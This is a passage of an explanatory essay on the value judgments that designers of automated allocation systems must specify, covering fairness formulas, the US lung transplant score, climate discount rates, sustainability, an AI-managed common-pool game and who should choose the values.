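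But the reply doesn't settle which household should come first. Even without bribes, grudges or bad moods, A comes first by need, B by gain and C by end state. Removing those influences also wouldn't close the gap in false alarms between the two groups, which comes from different levels of need and imperfect prediction. Rules for ranking whole allocations lead to further disagreements, and Hosseini and Khanna (2025) note in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* that no fairness axiom is universally accepted.

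People also disagree about which kinds of partiality are wrong. Public Discourse describes a hypothetical mother at a public pool who can save only one of two drowning children, and saves a stranger's son instead of her own daughter because his prospects are better. Most people would find her callous, but they would not say the same of a lifeguard who made that choice. A caseworker whose cousin applies for a flat is in the lifeguard's position. It is less clear whether a city should put long-term residents ahead of newcomers, which some people see as favouritism and others as a duty to its own community. People also disagree about sympathy for B's child, so an allocator that ignored it would be unbiased by some people's standards but not by others'.

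## The fairness values a designer must specify

A caseworker can spend a whole career without settling these disagreements because she decides one case at a time, but the designer of an automated allocator has to settle them in advance. Where the designer makes no choice, the software will still rank the applicants, but by a default that nobody intended, such as their order in the database. A language model told only to be fair will also fill the gaps, perhaps differently each time.

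### What to share out, and among whom

The city can judge its allocation of flats in several ways. If it counts resources, two households with identical flats have done equally well. That seems wrong if the flats are on the third floor with no lift and A's illness makes stairs difficult. If it counts welfare, meaning how satisfied people are, A may do well for a bad reason, since after years outdoors he may be content with a flat that B would find unbearable. The economist Amartya Sen raised both kinds of objection in his lecture *Equality of What?* (1979). He proposed counting capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do and be. The city would then check whether A can get to his clinic, cook a meal and lock his own door. It could instead count needs met, in which case a household with a decent home would gain nothing from a better one.

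Designers rarely measure any of these directly. Das lists some of the measures they use instead: quality-adjusted life years in medicine, the VI-SPDAT in homelessness services, and, in transplantation, a score for the severity of liver disease, which leaves out the rest of a patient's life.

The designer must also choose whether to count people or households. The flat would house one person from Household A or two from Household B, so B's gain of 25 points counts twice if the city counts people and once if it counts households. The designer must also decide whether to count people in the next town, or people not yet born. Often the choice of data settles this by default. The St. Louis records cover households that contacted the homelessness system, so an optimiser that uses only those records gives no weight to anyone who never contacted it.

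### Combining benefits into one score

Suppose a city can divide a fund among three people in three ways, and somebody has measured the benefits on a common scale. The totals differ because some people gain more than others from the same money. (The letters here stand for allocations, not for the households.)

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Sum | Product | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
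| Allocation A | 16 | 9 | 1 | **26** | 144 | 1 |
| Allocation B | 9 | 8 | 4 | 21 | **288** | 4 |
| Allocation C | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16 | 150 | **5** |

A social welfare function is a formula that combines everyone's benefits into one score for ranking allocations. The utilitarian function adds the benefits and ranks Allocation A highest. Multiplying them ranks B highest, because one very small benefit greatly lowers the product. Maximin uses only the worst-off person's benefit and ranks C highest. Das notes that computer scientists have mostly borrowed their objectives from economics, usually the sum and sometimes the product or maximin.

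All three belong to one family, the isoelastic social welfare function, which the economist Anthony Atkinson made popular in *On the Measurement of Inequality* (1970):

W = Σ *uᵢ*^(1 − *e*) / (1 − *e*), if *e* is not 1

W = Σ ln *uᵢ*, if *e* is 1

Here *uᵢ* is the benefit to person *i*, and *e* is a number, zero or higher, that measures aversion to inequality. When *e* is 0, the formula is a plain sum. When *e* is 1, it adds the logarithms of the benefits, which ranks allocations exactly as multiplying the benefits does. As *e* grows, the score depends more and more on the smallest benefit, and in the limit the formula becomes maximin.

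| *e* | Allocation A | Allocation B | Allocation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **26** | 21 | 16 |
| 0.5 | **16.00** | 15.66 | 13.84 |
| 1 | 4.97 | **5.66** | 5.01 |
| 4 | −0.3339 | **−0.0063** | −0.0069 |
| 5 | −0.2500 | −0.00108 | **−0.00099** |

Scores are comparable only within a row. The option with the highest score is chosen, which for negative scores means the one closest to zero. The choice changes from A to B at about *e* = 0.59 and from B to C at about *e* = 4.56.

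Few people have a view about whether *e* should be 2 or 3, but its meaning is fairly concrete. A small extra benefit counts 2^*e* times as much when it goes to a person who has half as much. This multiple is about 1.5 at the first switch and about 24 at the second. So a council that thinks a poorer person's gain should count double, or even ten times as much, will choose Allocation B without having to agree on an exact figure.

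Each choice has a drawback. Allocation A leaves one person with almost nothing so that another can have 16. Moving from B to C gives Person 3 one more unit but takes three from each of the other two, and the same trade would be justified under maximin even if it took three units from each of a thousand people. John Rawls, the philosopher most associated with maximin, proposed it for the basic institutions of a society, not for every waiting list. Researchers call the loss in the total the "price of fairness". Here that loss is 5 of the 26 units for Allocation B and 10 for Allocation C.

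The result also depends on whether the formula uses gains or final totals. Suppose the figures are gains from the fund, and each person already had 10 units. If the designer multiplies final totals instead of gains, Allocation A scores 26 × 19 × 11 = 5,434, B scores 4,788 and C scores 3,600. A now has the highest product, though the people and the money are the same. A designer who writes "maximise the product" must therefore also specify which quantities to multiply.

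### Having enough

Some philosophers think these formulas aim at the wrong thing. Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that it matters morally whether each person has enough, not whether some have less than others. An allocator built on this view needs a threshold for what counts as enough.

If 4 units are enough, Allocations B and C both give everyone enough, and the designer needs a further rule to choose between them. If 5 are enough, only C does. If the threshold is 9, no allocation gives everyone enough, and the designer must define which comes closest. Two people reach the threshold under Allocation A, one under B and none under C, so a rule that maximises the number of people who reach it favours A. But A leaves Person 3 short by 8 units, while the combined shortfall in B is 6, so a rule that minimises the total shortfall favours B.

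Judging an agency by how many people it lifts above a line rewards it for helping those just below the line and ignoring those far below it, who cost more to lift. Housing officials who have to report how many households reached "stability" face this temptation with or without a computer, but an optimiser would find every opportunity to raise the count this way.

### Equal shares and envy

Other standards avoid a common scale of benefit, because each person judges the shares by their own values. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions of two. An allocation among *n* people is proportional if each person considers their share worth at least 1/*n* of the whole. It is envy-free if nobody values another person's share above their own. If people value a bundle at the sum of its parts, an envy-free division of everything is also proportional, since a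 share worth at least as much as every other must be worth at least the average, which is 1/*n* of the whole.

In one of Han and colleagues' examples, you are one of four pirates dividing ten items that are worth $236 to you in total. You receive a trophy and a jacket, worth $73. A quarter of the total is $59, so you have your proportional share. You may still envy another pirate, depending on how the others split the rest. If one of them gets the diamond, the radio and the silver brick, which are worth $74 to you, you would prefer that bundle to yours. Removing any one of those items would end your envy, so the division still meets a weaker standard called "envy-free up to one good".

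Theorists use weaker standards because the strict ones are often impossible to meet when goods can't be divided. Another is the maximin share, the value you could guarantee yourself by dividing the items into one bundle per person and taking the worst. These standards help with dividing an estate among heirs or computing time among laboratories, but not with choosing which of two households gets a single flat. One of the two bundles would be empty, so each household's maximin share is zero, and giving the flat to either household satisfies the standard. Either choice is also envy-free up to one good, because removing the flat removes the envy.

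Proportionality and envy-freeness assume that everyone has an equal claim. Das observes that in housing and transplantation, people mostly argue about who has priority and why. If two households did have equal claims, a lottery would give each a proportional and envy-free chance, though the loser would still envy the winner afterwards.

### Responsibility, rights and ties

Under a social welfare function, an allocation's score doesn't depend on who gets which benefit. If Persons 1 and 3 swapped places in Allocation A, its score would be the same. But many people think the past matters. Suppose a man lost his last home because he stopped paying the rent, while a woman lost hers in a fire. Some egalitarians would compensate people for bad luck but not for their own choices, which would strengthen the woman's claim. Others think a person sleeping outdoors needs a home however he lost his last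 one.

The first view is hard to apply fairly, because A may have stopped paying when he fell ill, and his file may not show this. Judgements about merit can also turn into judgements about class. Das recalls the Seattle committee that chose patients for scarce dialysis treatment in the 1960s and relied heavily on "social worth", judged largely by economic status. A safer version rewards a specific act that anyone can verify, such as donating an organ. A designer who ignores responsibility is also making a choice, which is to give conduct no weight.

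A designer must also decide whether rights can be outweighed. An optimiser might improve the city's score by evicting a tenant who would cope well elsewhere and giving A the flat. If the tenant's right to stay is just another weighted item in the score, a large enough benefit to somebody else will outweigh it. To make the right absolute, the designer has to remove the eviction from the options before scoring starts. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such limits "side constraints". They can change the result even when the formula stays the same. If everyone is guaranteed at least 4 units, Allocation A is excluded and maximising the plain sum leads to B. If the guarantee is 6, none of the three allocations is permissible, and the designer must specify which promise the program should break.

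Groups sometimes claim such guarantees too. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) models regions that merge their transplant waiting lists. Merging wastes fewer organs, so in principle every region could gain. But when regions differ, a utilitarian rule that treats all patients alike often takes so many organs from high-supply regions that they would have been better off alone. Okada therefore looks for the best policy that leaves no region worse off than before, except by an amount the designer can make as small as they like. High-supply regions may need this guarantee to stay in the scheme. But a patient in a region with few donors could fairly object that her address shouldn't affect her chance of getting a kidney.

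A designer must specify how to break ties, because the rule can decide many cases. The VI-SPDAT gives whole-number scores, so in a large city dozens of households may share each score. If the software sorts households by score and leaves ties in their original order, the one with the earliest application number may always come first. The city might want that, since waiting time is a common criterion, but it favours people who knew how to apply early. A lottery avoids this. Maximin also produces ties, because it ranks (6, 5, 5) and (20, 20, 5) equally. The usual fix is leximin, which compares the second-worst-off people when the worst-off are equal, and so on upwards.

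### Different rules for different goods

A designer doesn't have to choose one rule for everything. Under Jon Elster's idea of local justice, which Das applies to algorithms, each kind of institution develops its own principles. Das mentions three based on welfare (greatest need, best end state and greatest gain). Das also mentions status, as in quotas; age and sex, as in "women and children first" on lifeboats; waiting time; power and influence, as when universities favour the children of former students; and lotteries.

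There may be good reasons for some of these differences. Das describes work with Nguyen and Garnett in which putting the most vulnerable first often had a higher price of fairness than giving the resource to whoever gained most. They suggest that this could partly explain why people accept triage in a short emergency, even though it abandons some patients. But a homelessness service runs for decades, and people who knew it would always pass them over might reasonably stop seeing it as theirs.

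However, local rules can combine to produce a bad overall result. A selective school might turn down a child because her marks are too low, while a supported housing provider turns down her family because its need is not quite severe enough. Each institution has followed a defensible rule, yet the family gets nothing from either, and a designer who works on only one of the systems will not see this combined effect.

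People also disagree within a single domain. Kube and colleagues (2022) ran the St. Louis experiment with 458 participants, and Pokharel and colleagues later repeated it with language models. In the last task, participants saw only forecasts of how each household would fare in transitional housing and in an emergency shelter. Of the 179 who were not told whom to favour, 94 consistently chose the household forecast to do best in transitional housing, 67 consistently chose the one forecast to do worst in a shelter, and 18 did neither. The forecasts had three levels (low, medium and high), which were too coarse to test whether anyone was following the greatest-gain rule.

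These convictions depended partly on what participants had seen earlier. Among those with a consistent style, about 65 per cent of those who had seen forecasts in an earlier task favoured the best prospects, compared with 34 per cent of those who hadn't. The participants were online workers, mostly white and male, so caseworkers might respond differently.

An earlier task, in which participants chose one household from each of ten pairs, suggests that better information can sharpen the disagreement. When participants saw only descriptions, both groups picked the household with better prospects about four times out of ten. When they also saw forecasts, the people who favoured good prospects picked that household 6.8 times on average, and the people who favoured vulnerable households picked it 2.7 times. The forecasts helped people apply their own rules, which were opposed.

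How often the rules conflict depends on how detailed the data are. When the researchers drew random pairs of households from the St. Louis records and used the three risk levels, the two rules led to different choices for only 1.5 per cent of pairs. With exact probabilities, the choices differed for 33.5 per cent of pairs and 63.1 per cent of groups of five households. A city that replaces a rough scale with a precise model may therefore discover a conflict of values it had not noticed before. US homelessness policy already contains this conflict, because services are supposed to put people at the highest risk first, while evaluators often judge those services by how many clients stay housed for two years.

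### The US lung score

The formula that ranks Americans waiting for donor lungs is an example of a full specification. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the national rules, introduced it in 2023. Every candidate gets a score out of 100 for each available organ, and the candidate with the highest score has priority. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) lists the weights used in the score before and after a change that took effect in May 2026.

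| Component | Who gains points | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | People likely to die within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Post-transplant outcomes | People likely to live longer in the five years after one | 25 | 23.61 |
| Candidate biology | People whose blood type, antibodies or height make suitable donors rare | 15 | 14.17 |
| Patient access | People who joined the list before 18 (now 18.89 points) and people who have donated an organ (4.72) | 25 | 23.61 |
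| Placement efficiency | People whose hospital is close to the donor's | 10 | 15 |

The first component gives priority to need and the second to the best end state. Together they come close to favoring the greatest gain, since the ideal candidate would die soon without the lungs and live long with them. The biology points compensate for bad luck. For instance, candidates with blood type O can normally accept lungs only from type O donors, so they get the full 4.72 points, while candidates with type AB get none. Past donors get points as a reward for a good deed. Distance has no moral importance in itself, but long journeys cost money and take time.

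The weights are only part of the specification, because each component also has a curve. For waiting-list survival it is:

points = 23.61 × (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1) / 24

Here *d* is the number of days the patient can expect to live in the coming year without a transplant. A fall in *d* from 365 to 335 adds 0.3 points, while a fall from 60 to 30 adds 4.4. The same 30 days therefore count almost 15 times as much for the sicker patient, which gives strong priority to the worst-off, much as a high *e* does.

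Points for expected survival after a transplant rise at a constant rate of 4.72 per extra year. Having donated an organ also earns 4.72 points, so a past donation counts as much as one extra expected year of life. Joining the list before 18 earns 18.89 points, slightly more than the 17.9 that an adult with 30 days to live gets for urgency. Someone who joins just after turning 18 gets none of those 18.89 points. Anyone can calculate these equivalences from the policy, though few people would have guessed them from the table and some might reject them.

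The recent change began with people ignoring the formula. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, documented a rise in lungs allocated out of list order, skipping patients with higher scores. The rise correlated with the introduction of the score in 2023. The agency had a serious reason to act, because a ranking protects patients only if organisations follow it. But when the network's lung committee met on 17 November 2025, skipping had recently declined, and members worried about short patients and children. The vice chair suggested that organisations may take shortcuts when a list is very long, but members wanted to understand the causes better. According to the minutes from OPTN (2025), twelve members recommended no change for now. When asked which option they would choose if they had to, nine picked the 15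 per cent weight with a new distance curve, and three abstained.

Three days later the board adopted that option as an emergency measure, by 30 votes to 2. According to the board summary (OPTN, 2025), weights above 15 per cent were associated with more deaths on the waiting list in the simulations. At 15 per cent, the committee's figures showed lungs travelling about 100 nautical miles less and a small rise in deaths that was within the margin of error. The shortest candidates, who are disproportionately women, already had the lowest transplant rates, and the simulations suggested their rates might fall slightly further.

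The new curve matters more than the five-percentage-point increase in weight. Under the old formulas, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor scored about 1.25 points less than a patient 400 miles away. Raising the weight alone would have widened that gap to about 1.9 points, but with the new curve it is 9 points, which is worth nearly two expected years of life after the transplant.

The trade magazine *RT* reported that, under the score used before this change, the most urgent 5 per cent of patients were about a third as likely to die waiting as under the system before 2017. *RT* also covered a study from the Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University that modelled the amendment. According to *RT*, people who are hard to match, such as those with blood type O, lose more priority when distance counts for more.

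Many of the doctors and patients who commented on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* want the old weights back, but they don't all want the same values. Two transplant directors in Tampa argued that the score already disadvantages older patients because it rewards long survival after surgery. Another commenter, Neeraj Sinha, thought American lung transplantation favours the very sickest too much, and wanted priority to fall once a patient is too ill to benefit greatly. If distance must count for more, he would take the points only from children, whose advantage he considers overwhelming anyway, and taper their priority up to about age 21 instead of ending it at 18.

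The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026, and public comments were still arriving in July. As an emergency measure, the change lapses after twelve months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it.

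## The sustainability values a designer must specify

The lung score counts survival for only five years after a transplant, and giving someone lungs this year does not reduce the supply in 2100. But an allocator that shares out fish, groundwater or public money affects what later users get. People often want such an allocator to be "sustainable". That requires value judgments, though people often treat it as a technical target like a maximum temperature.

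Suppose a bay can support at most 1,000 tonnes of fish. The stock grows slowly when there are few fish to breed, and also when there are so many that food runs short. In a standard model of a fast-breeding species, a stock of 200 tonnes adds 64 tonnes a year, a stock of 500 adds 100, and a stock of 800 adds 64 again. All three levels are sustainable, because a fleet that catches only what the stock adds can carry on indefinitely. The middle level gives the biggest catch, but the highest leaves 300 more tonnes in the water for seals, divers and bad years. Biologists can supply these figures, but the figures alone don't determine how many fish people ought to leave. Because nobody can count fish exactly, somebody also has to decide what risk of collapse to accept.

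In Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability*, the ethicist Nikolaj Møller notes that ideas such as "eco-friendly" involve value judgments, and that many of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, such as ending poverty, are moral aims. These aims can conflict. A lower catch limit protects the fish but may make a poor fishing village poorer this year.

### The Ramsey rule

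To compare a catch today with a catch in 2050, an optimiser needs a discount rate, the yearly rate at which future benefits and harms count for less than present ones. If the designer leaves it out, the rate is zero. Economists often derive it from a rule named after the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey:

r = d + ng

Here *r* is the discount rate for goods, and *g* is the yearly growth in average consumption. *d* is pure time preference, the rate at which people's welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. *n* measures aversion to inequality between richer and poorer generations, as *e* did for people alive now.

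An extra pound therefore counts for less when it goes to a richer generation. When consumption grows by *g* a year, the pound's value falls by about *n* × *g* a year, and pure time preference reduces it by a further *d*. If later generations are poorer, *g* is negative, and the *n* × *g* term makes their gains count for more.

Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, treats *g* as a matter of fact, though a very uncertain one. *d* is a value, because no measurement could show how much the welfare of a person in 2100 matters. *n* is partly factual, because researchers can try to measure how much less extra money does for people who already have plenty, and partly a value, because some people also think inequality is bad in itself. Economists have tried to infer *n* from what governments do. If British taxes aimed at equal sacrifice, they implied an *n* of 1.97 in 1973–4 and 1.3 to 1.4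 in the late 1990s. Those figures reflect the politics of the time, and Greaves points out that the *n* people use is not necessarily the one they should use.

A designer can also change the discount rate by accident. In the standard model, *n* represents aversion to risk, to inequality among people alive now, and to inequality between generations. A council that raises *n* because it cares about poor residents will also discount the future more heavily if it expects growth. It might not want that, especially if the people who will suffer most from a future drought are poorer than the taxpayers who could prevent it. Greaves discusses models that let designers set the three attitudes separately.

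### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over these numbers followed a 2006 review of climate change that the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government. Stern recommended strong, immediate action. The economist William Nordhaus replied in 2007 that countries should start more slowly and do more over time.

| | *d* | *n* | *g* | *r* | What a loss of 1,000,000 in a century counts as today |
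|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | about 249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | about 4,700 |

If a sea wall costs 100,000 today and will prevent that loss, an optimiser will build it using Stern's numbers but not using Nordhaus's. Summaries differ on Nordhaus's rate. Greaves gives 5 per cent for Nordhaus's 2008 book, while *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives 4.5 per cent as his long-term rate. Even at 4.5 per cent, the loss would count as only about 12,000.

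Only part of this dispute is about whether future people matter. Pure time preference accounts for 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates. The rest comes from *n* and *g*, because Nordhaus, compared with Stern, expected later generations to be richer and gave less weight to gains for richer people. If Nordhaus had adopted Stern's *d* and kept his other numbers, the loss would have counted as about 18,000, which is still too little to justify the wall.

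They also disagreed about where the numbers should come from. Nordhaus argued that the discount rate should be inferred from the market, and cited returns on capital of around 6 per cent. He accused Stern of imposing his own ethics and "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire". His objection was partly about opportunity cost. If other investments return 5.5 per cent and the wall returns 2 per cent, future people would be better off if the city invested the money elsewhere and left them the proceeds.

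Greaves replies that the two rates serve different purposes. The Ramsey rule is used to judge whether building the wall is better than spending the money on ourselves now, and the market return is used to judge whether some other investment would be better still. A better alternative is a good reason to reject the wall only if somebody will actually make that investment and pass it on. Market rates also leave out the harm that investors do to other people, such as pollution, and they mostly reflect people's plans for their own old age. Preferring a holiday now to one at 70 doesn't show how much someone values the welfare of people born in 2100.

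Experts on discounting agree more than this dispute suggests. Drupp and colleagues surveyed over 200 academics who had published on the subject. The rates they recommended ran from 0 to 10 per cent, with a median of 2, but over three-quarters found 2 per cent acceptable and 92 per cent were comfortable with a rate somewhere between 1 and 3. That range is a useful guide for a designer, but the choice within it can still change the decision. The loss of 1,000,000 counts as about 370,000 at 1 per cent and 52,000 at 3 per cent, so the wall passes at 1 per cent and fails at 3. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly warns that choosing a rate involves difficult ethical judgements and dictates the result.

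A council that can't choose between rates shouldn't simply average them. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed instead averaging the weights that the rates give to a future loss. Suppose the council thinks 1 per cent and 5 per cent are equally likely to be right. For a loss a century away, the weights are 370,000 and 7,600. Their average is about 189,000, which is the weight a single rate of 1.7 per cent would give. For a loss ten years away, the same method gives a rate of 2.8 per cent. The effective rate falls with time because the weight at 5 per cent shrinks faster, until it adds almost nothing to the average. Greaves reports wide agreement that something like Weitzman's conclusion is correct, though economists disagree about why. However, a falling rate can lead planners to reverse a decision later without having learned anything new. The method also suits a council that is unsure of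 the right rate better than one whose members are each sure of a different rate.

### Discounting people's welfare

Economists have good reason to discount goods, since later generations may be richer. Discounting welfare itself, as a positive *d* does, is harder to justify. The main argument against it is impartiality. Curing a headache is worth the same in any year if the pain and everything else about the patient are the same.

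Greaves adds an example that doesn't rely on comparing different people. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next, her life would go slightly better in the next, and nobody else would be affected. The later life seems clearly preferable, but a positive *d* can rank the earlier one higher. Discounting also has other odd implications. If the same rate applies to the past, deaths long ago were worse than deaths today. If it applies only to the future, people will make choices they can foresee regretting. Someone who discounts tomorrow heavily may choose one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday, knowing that by Wednesday he will wish he had waited.

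Defenders of discounting reply that morality doesn't require complete impartiality. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, criticise Stern for ignoring "agent-relative" ethics, which allows people to give more weight to those close to them. They trace this view to Hume and think it probably matches public attitudes around the world. But time is a poor measure of closeness. With *d* at 1.5 per cent, someone living 300 years from now counts more than four times as much as someone living 400 years from now, though people today have practically the same connection to both. The rate also puts strangers alive now ahead of a voter's own great-grandchildren.

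The argument from sacrifice is more persuasive. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, on some plausible assumptions, a zero *d* would require people to save over two-thirds of their income for later generations, who would probably be richer anyway. But a higher *n* would also reduce the required saving, and it would do so because later generations are richer, which is why the sacrifice seems unreasonable. Or a council could count everyone's welfare equally and separately limit how much it asks of present taxpayers. That limit would make clear how much the allocator was holding back from future people, which is hard to see in a percentage like *d*.

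Some theorists also discount because an endless future makes total welfare infinite or undefined, so an optimiser can't rank its options. The economist Partha Dasgupta replied that any positive rate, however tiny, solves this problem. Stern instead based his 0.1 per cent on the yearly risk of human extinction from causes other than climate change, which implies a chance of nearly one in ten that nobody will be alive in a century. Someone who values all welfare equally can accept this rate because it is a forecast.

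Experts disagree about *d* as well. In Drupp and colleagues' survey, the most common answer was zero, but the median was 0.5 per cent and the mean was 1.1 per cent.

Democracy doesn't settle the matter, because future people can't vote. Greaves contrasts the economist Stephen Marglin, who thought a democratic government should reflect only the preferences of its present citizens, with Arthur Pigou, who called it a trustee for the unborn as well. A designer who programs an allocator with the average voter's time preference is adopting Marglin's view.

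### What may replace a fish

An optimiser that maximises discounted welfare may choose a plan that leaves later people worse off. Many people think sustainability rules this out, but they disagree about what must last. On the weak view, associated with the economist Robert Solow, each generation should pass on at least as much total capital as it inherited. It may use up natural capital, such as forests and fish, if it replaces them with enough machines, buildings, knowledge or savings. On the strong view, which Herman Daly defended, some natural capital has no adequate substitute, so people have to preserve it whatever else they build.

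Suppose the bay holds 500 tonnes of fish, worth $4,000 a tonne after costs. The fast-breeding species yields 100 tonnes a year, worth $400,000. Selling the entire stock would raise $2 million, which would have to earn 20 per cent a year to replace that income, so an allocator following the weak view would normally protect the fish. But a species that breeds an eighth as fast yields only $50,000 a year, while $2 million invested at 5.5 per cent earns $110,000. The same allocator could let the fleet catch every fish, provided that the town kept the money invested. At a return of 1.4 per cent, the money would earn only $28,000, so the allocator would protect the fish. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that even a sole owner may profit from fishing a slow-breeding species to extinction.

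Under the strong view, the allocator would keep the stock above some minimum however much the fund could earn, because money can't feed seals or bring back an extinct species. The designer would write this as a limit that no benefit can outweigh, like the tenant's right to stay in her flat. Somebody still has to choose the minimum and decide which parts of nature get this protection, because if every part did, nobody could build a house on a field.

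Suppose rain adds 10 million cubic metres of water a year to an aquifer and farms pump out 15 million. On the weak view, the farms may take the extra 5 million if they put aside enough to compensate later users, perhaps by paying for a desalination plant. On the strong view, the allocator would cap pumping at 10 million, or lower if springs and wetlands need some of the water. Heavy pumping can also compact the ground and permanently reduce how much water it can hold. But a strict cap makes little sense for an aquifer that filled thousands of years ago and now gets almost no rain, because nobody could ever use the water. Daly proposed using such resources no faster than people develop renewable substitutes.

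The weak view depends on people saving the proceeds. The Pacific island state of Nauru mined most of its phosphate and put part of the income into a trust, then lost most of the money through bad investments and overspending. The view also requires prices that make fish comparable with harbours, and those prices may change. Greaves warns that people are more likely to forget this when they treat all consumption as one quantity. If incomes triple while wild fish become rare, a fish may be worth far more in 2100 than now, and an optimiser that discounts it like any other good will keep too few.

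### An AI in charge of a common pool

An AI system has managed a shared resource for real people, but only in a game. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, describes a game in which groups of four online players shared a pool of 200 units. In each round, a manager divided units among the players, who chose how much to keep as earnings and how much to return. Returned units grew by 40 per cent, but the pool could never exceed 200 or recover from zero. If everybody kept 29 per cent of what they received, the pool would last indefinitely, but any one player could earn more by keeping more, at the others' expense.

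The researchers trained the manager by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour to raise a score. It practised on virtual players, which were neural networks trained to imitate the people who had played 537 earlier games. Its score was the total that all four players kept over 40 rounds. A unit counted the same in every round and for every player, so *d* and *n* in the Ramsey rule were both zero. The score included nothing for equality or for units left in the pool at the end.

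Koster and colleagues compared this manager with three fixed rules, each with 40 groups of new players. One rule divided the pool equally, one divided it in proportion to what each player had just returned, and one mixed the two. Under equal division, people could keep everything without losing their share, and all four players were still active at the end in only 5 per cent of games. The mixed rule raised this to 30 per cent. Under the proportional rule, 60 per cent of games lasted, but never with all four players, because anyone who returned nothing even once got nothing from then on.

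Under the AI, 65 per cent of games lasted, and all four players were still active in 55 per cent of these. Players earned about 150 per cent more in total than under the proportional rule, the best of the other three. Earnings were also more equal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything, was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 under the proportional rule. Equal division and the mixed rule had even lower coefficients, about 0.1, but mainly because everybody earned so little.

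The AI shared units fairly equally when the pool was full and favoured players who returned more when it was low. It cut off those who returned nothing, usually for one to five rounds, then made a generous offer to draw them back. The researchers turned the main idea into a simple rule that divides a fraction of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned. The equal fraction is (*R*/200)^22, where *R* is the number of units in the pool. A full pool is therefore divided equally, but the equal part falls to 32 per cent at 190 units and 10 per cent at 180.

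In a second experiment, players earned about as much under this rule as under the AI, and their earnings were more equal. After the researchers retrained the AI on more data, it produced higher earnings than the rule but less equality, as one might expect from a score that ignored equality. Players preferred the rule, which they rated as fairer and easier to understand. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the researchers explained how the rule worked but told players only the AI's goal.

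The experiment shows that a machine can find a good way to sustain a resource once people have given it a goal. But the pool lasted because sustaining it raised the players' later earnings. Nobody inherited the pool, and if the final round were known, the best plan for that round under the AI's score would be to let the players take everything. A designer who cares about the next group would have to add a value for what remains, and would then face the same choices about discounting and substitutes as the managers of a real fishery.

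Real users may also need less management than these players did. *Collective action and cooperation among users of common-pool resources* notes that communities have prevented overuse by developing institutions to govern themselves, the subject of political scientist Elinor Ostrom's best-known work. But *How experience affects sustainable behavior when sharing a common pool resource* (2026) reports that most people struggle to learn to act sustainably even with cooperative partners, partly because they find it hard to learn how the resource and the other users will respond. Software could help by forecasting the stock, without deciding who gets the fish. The players in Koster and colleagues' game couldn't talk to each other or make rules, so its results don't show whether the AI would do better than a fishing village that can do both.

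## Who should choose the values

The researchers who trained the pool's AI manager chose its goal, and the players had no say in it. Few people would object to that in a game, but more would object if engineers chose the goal of a city's software for allocating flats in the same way. Many people think machines may predict outcomes and apply rules, but people must choose the values, and those who will live under a rule should have some part in choosing it.

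### The case for leaving values to people

Citizens disagree about need and gain even when they are well informed and arguing in good faith. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls called the causes of such disagreement "the burdens of judgment". They include evidence that is hard to weigh, vague moral concepts, and differences in people's life experiences. The St. Louis experiment is a small example, since better forecasts increased disagreement among the participants. If more information doesn't bring agreement, nobody can defend a machine's ranking by saying that everyone with the same information would accept it.

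When the city sends B to a shelter, it uses public power under a rule that she may reasonably reject. On this view, it therefore owes her a say in making the rule and a reason for the result. In the 1990s, Norman Daniels and James Sabin, who studied how American health insurers ration care, proposed four conditions for meeting such an obligation. The allocator must publish its decisions and the reasons for them. Fair-minded people must be able to see those reasons as relevant. Patients must be able to appeal, and the allocator must revise its rules when new evidence appears. Someone must also make sure that the other three conditions are met. A patient who loses under such a process may still think the rule is wrong, but she can see why others chose it and try to change it.

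Data & Society, a research institute, describes a 2007 meeting in Dallas about revising the national algorithm that matches kidneys from dead donors to patients. The first speaker who was neither a medical doctor nor a PhD was a man with polycystic kidney disease, which gradually destroys the kidneys. The experts presumably knew more than he did about survival rates. But medicine can't determine how much an extra year of life for one patient should count against a longer wait for another, and he was one of the people the answer would affect.

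Someone also has to be accountable for the rule. If it turns out badly, residents can vote out the councillors who adopted it, and a court can order the city to explain it. Officials can switch off a program but can't hold it accountable. Albania's AI minister, for instance, can't lose an election or go to prison. A program that seems to be in charge may help the real decision-makers avoid blame, since they can tell a rejected applicant that the computer made the decision.

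A good rule may also be harder to put into practice if nobody had a say in it. *Fair governance with humans and machines* cites research finding that how fair people think procedures are affects how legitimate they consider a government's actions and whether they obey the law.

Software could make each allocation by applying a rule that a council had debated and published.

### Choices between options on a par

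Those arguments would apply even if a machine could find the right answer. Goodman (2021) argues in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* that some questions of value have no right answer.

The argument relies on the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par". In Chang's example, someone chooses between apple pie and lemon sorbet on taste alone, and neither tastes better to her. If they tasted equally good, a small improvement to the pie, such as whipped cream, should make her prefer it. But she may still have no preference, in which case the plain pie and the sorbet were not equally good, although neither was better. She can't be missing any information, because she has tried both and knows how they taste to her.

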